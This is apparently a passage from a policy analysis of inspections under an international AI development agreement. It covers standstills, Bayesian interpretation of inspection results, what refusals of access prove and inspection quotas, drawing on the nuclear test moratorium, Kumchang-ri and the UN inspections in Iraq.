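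CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, an imperfect precedent for an AI standstill. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, but the moratorium became firm only seven months later, after many hurried tests. It held for nearly three years while the treaty talks struggled, partly over verification, and collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An AI standstill should therefore begin without warning. It should also end on a fixed date, because otherwise A could keep B idle by calling every result inconclusive.

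If B's agents use 80,000 chips, an eight-and-a-half-day standstill idles about 16 million chip-hours, worth about $33 million at an assumed $2 each. B would worry more about falling behind, since A's own laboratories could use the time to catch up. A should therefore have to stop the same kinds of work for the same period, which would also make A think harder before accusing anyone. A shared halt isn't perfectly fair, because a state with a small laboratory gives up much less, and companies in countries outside the agreement could carry on.

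The agreement could also make the accuser pay compensation. But if accusers had to pay whenever a claim turned out false, a poorer state with good evidence might keep quiet. It would be better to charge only for requests that had no reasonable basis.

A standstill would help most when the accuser is nearly convinced. In the first section's example, if A was 90% sure, it would wait for a check only if waiting caused it no more than about 1.1 units of harm. If B's work really stops, waiting does A almost no harm. Hidden chips are the exception, because A cannot tell whether they have stopped. If the agreement also included Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models, a short inspection could take place during that wait without adding delay.

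### What the result does to A's belief

No inspection is perfect, so the value of a finding depends on how often inspectors are wrong and on how likely the claim was before they arrived. Bayes' rule combines the two:

probability after a positive finding = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose the prior, the probability that a claim is true before the inspection, is 10%, and inspectors confirm 70% of true claims and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the inspectors confirm 70 and miss 30. Of the 900 false claims, they wrongly confirm 45 and reject 855. So 70 of the 115 positive findings are correct, or 61%, and 30 of the 885 negative findings are wrong, or 3.4%.

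| A's belief before | After a positive finding | After a clean finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 74% |

In the first section's example, racing was the better choice for A once it thought the claim was more than 14% likely to be true. A clean finding brings A below that level only if A started below about 35%. A government that started at 50% would still have a reason to race after inspectors cleared its rival.

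An unlikely claim creates the opposite problem. A positive finding raises A's estimate that the claim is true from 2% to 22%, which is enough to make A race even though the claim is still probably false. The sensible response is a second check by different people using different methods. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, another positive finding would raise the probability to 80%.

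These error rates are invented but plausible. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA usually sets its false-alarm rate at 5% or less and plans for a detection rate of either 90% or 20%, depending on the level of assurance it wants. At a 20% detection rate, a clean finding would lower A's belief only from 10% to 8.6%, which hardly justifies an inspection. At 90%, it would lower A's belief to 1.2%. To make a positive finding more convincing, inspectors should concentrate on reducing false alarms. With a 70% detection rate, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise A's belief after a positive finding from 61% to 89%.

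Nobody has measured either rate for an AI inspection. A neutral body could estimate both with the blind controls described earlier, and should publish them instead of a single probability that B is guilty. A, B and the other governments start with different priors, so each could use the rates to draw its own conclusion from the finding.

### What a refusal proves

B might also refuse to let anyone in, as North Korea did in 1993. The IAEA's glossary treats a denial of access as a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from a diversion or that stops the agency from ruling one out. That is about right, because a refusal is a problem that somebody has to resolve, but not proof of guilt.

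How much a refusal should count as evidence depends on how often innocent states refuse. If 60% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises A's belief that the state is guilty from 10% to 25%. If AI secrets are so valuable that half of innocent states would refuse, that belief rises only to 12%. Better protection for secrets would therefore also make a refusal more informative, because innocent states would have fewer reasons to refuse.

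Iraq shows that obstruction can be misleading. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, yet its officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The paper explains that Iraq's leaders saw little chance of getting sanctions lifted whether they revealed more or kept denying, and that they had trouble controlling their own officials.

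An agreement can attach an automatic consequence to refusal, so that members don't have to guess at motives. The simplest would be to continue B's standstill, but not A's, until the inspectors got in. An innocent B could end it at any time by admitting the inspectors, and the other members wouldn't have to declare B guilty to keep it in place.

### Two searches that found nothing

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear plant near Kumchang-ri. Such a plant would have broken a 1994 agreement under which the North had frozen its weapons programme. The United States had good reason for suspicion. The military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working there, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, and the site's dams and pipeline could have cooled a reactor. FAS's *Kumchangni* records a South Korean politician's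 warning that the North would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

North Korea first said it stored food at the suspect site and wanted $300 million to let the Americans inspect it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea agreed to an inspection on March 16, 1999, after four rounds of talks, in return for a potato-growing project. The United States insisted that its food aid was separate from the deal. NTI puts that aid at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

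Fourteen Americans reached the site 65 days after the deal and spent three days there. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints their government's account. They measured and filmed every underground area, crossing the tunnels repeatedly at their own pace, and found mostly bare rock with no sign that anyone had installed equipment. On June 25 the United States concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the agreement. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor, although North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team visited in May 2000 and found nothing changed.

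The UN inspectors who returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, now led by Hans Blix, had much faster access. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that they had made more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice. They had found a few empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction. They showed they could catch a violation when, with help from outside missile experts, they established that one type of Iraqi missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres. By March 7, Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under their supervision.

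The inspectors couldn't show what had happened to Iraq's old weapons. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Security Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he also asked Iraq for credible evidence that they didn't. Iraq had few records of the destruction in 1991, and measuring chemicals poured into the ground years earlier was nearly hopeless. The inspectors asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted their terms by March 7.

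That day, Blix said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that the remaining work would "not take years, nor weeks, but months". The UN withdrew the inspectors on March 18, and the war began the next day. According to the US WMD Commission's *Case Study*, investigators later found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

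At Kumchang-ri, the Americans wanted to know whether one named place contained a reactor, which they could find out in three days underground. Iraq, by contrast, had to show that weapons it had once owned no longer existed anywhere in the country. Testing A's three statements about B's laboratory is more like the Kumchang-ri case, but testing a suspicion that B has moved its agents to some unknown building is more like the Iraqi one.

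The American government's trust in a finding also depended on who inspected. It sent its own experts to Kumchang-ri and let them decide how to search, so it had little reason to distrust the result. In Iraq, it had to weigh UN inspectors' findings against its own intelligence, which was wrong. This weakens the case for neutral bodies. Chemical weapons rules keep the accuser's citizens off the inspection team, and an AI agreement that did the same should at least let the accuser's experts study the evidence afterwards.

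The largest difference was probably in what evidence would have changed the accuser's mind. The WMD Commission found that American analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and that some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. No inspection can clear a country when its accuser reasons this way. In 1999 the American government had a reason to want a clear answer, because Congress would release $35 million for the 1994 agreement only if the president could certify that North Korea had no nuclear activities outside it.

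In principle, repeated clean findings should reduce even a strong suspicion. With the error rates above, four would lower A's suspicion from 90% to below 14% if their errors were independent. But hundreds of clean visits in Iraq did not do so, partly because intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq was moving its weapons by truck. If one explanation covers every empty site, many visits provide little more evidence than one. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. In the invented case, A could explain away any number of clean reports from B's laboratory by pointing to hidden chips, so a second inspection there would be less useful than a better count of B's chips.

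### How many requests are too many

An accuser can also abuse inspections by asking for too many. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 14 inspections of an innocent state have a 51% chance of producing at least one positive finding. MIRI's draft treaty allows 20 a year, which would raise the chance to 64%. If each of those 20 brought an eight-and-a-half-day standstill, B's research would stop for 170 days a year. Making A stop work too would discourage excessive requests, but a state that had fallen far behind might still think it worthwhile to halt both programs.

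A quota is the obvious protection, but the test-ban talks show how hard it is to agree on one. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union suggested three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet side was again talking about two or three. American negotiators had earlier objected to a quota based on "a purely political decision", according to *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*. Yet the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that their own government could not agree on how many inspections it needed.

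President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, which contained few military secrets. The Americans could accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year as 15 over five years, and ask for ten more in the Kuriles alone. Even if they could use only four of the 15 and three of the ten in any one year, they could make seven inspections in a year when they most needed them. But on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

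The five-year quota would suit an AI agreement well, because A could save its requests for a crisis. Wiesner expected the Soviet side to object that a country could use all its requests at once and then leave the agreement, but the yearly limit would prevent that. The regional quota would work much less well, because the most suspicious activity and the most valuable secrets in AI are likely to be in the same few laboratories, whereas the Kuriles had many suspicious tremors and few secrets.

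### If the claim is true

Confirming a claim would not automatically save the agreement. In the first section's example, once A is certain the claim is true, A loses 100 if it keeps to the agreement and 40 if it races, so confirmation alone gives A a reason to race. A may also learn from the confirmation that B's method works.

Confirmation makes the agreement more stable only if A expects B to stop. Suppose A would lose 5 if B stopped now, because B has already learned something, and 100 if B only pretended to stop. A would then do better to stay if it thought B was at least 63% likely to really stop. Inspectors could raise that likelihood by staying in the laboratory after the finding, withdrawing the agents' permission to start training runs, and watching the job logs.

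Catching B would arguably strengthen the agreement in the long run. Baker argues that weak verification makes cheating more likely because it deters less, gives states a reason to cheat before others do, and makes a cheat harder to stop. A prompt finding against B would show the other members that the checks work. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on graduated penalties, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. B would then know what it had to do to stay in the agreement, and A could try these penalties before racing.

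This assumes that B still wants the agreement. If B thinks a few more months would give it a lasting and decisive lead, neither market access nor tighter inspections will matter much to it. Daley similarly argues that a leader that expects to win outright has little reason to join an agreement that lets others watch it.

A might also attack B's data centres, which would be worse than racing. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the United States invaded Iraq mainly because it feared that a nuclear Iraq would quickly gain a great deal of power. Other scholars explain the war differently, but if the essay is right, the United States went to war over a shift in power that was not happening. Proof that B was about to overtake everyone would give A a stronger reason to attack than the United States had.

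If the finding comes before B has trained its next model, B can comply by changing some permissions and cancelling a run, and inspectors can check that it has. If the finding comes later, B would have to delete a model that it may have copied, and A would have to take B's word that no copy was left.
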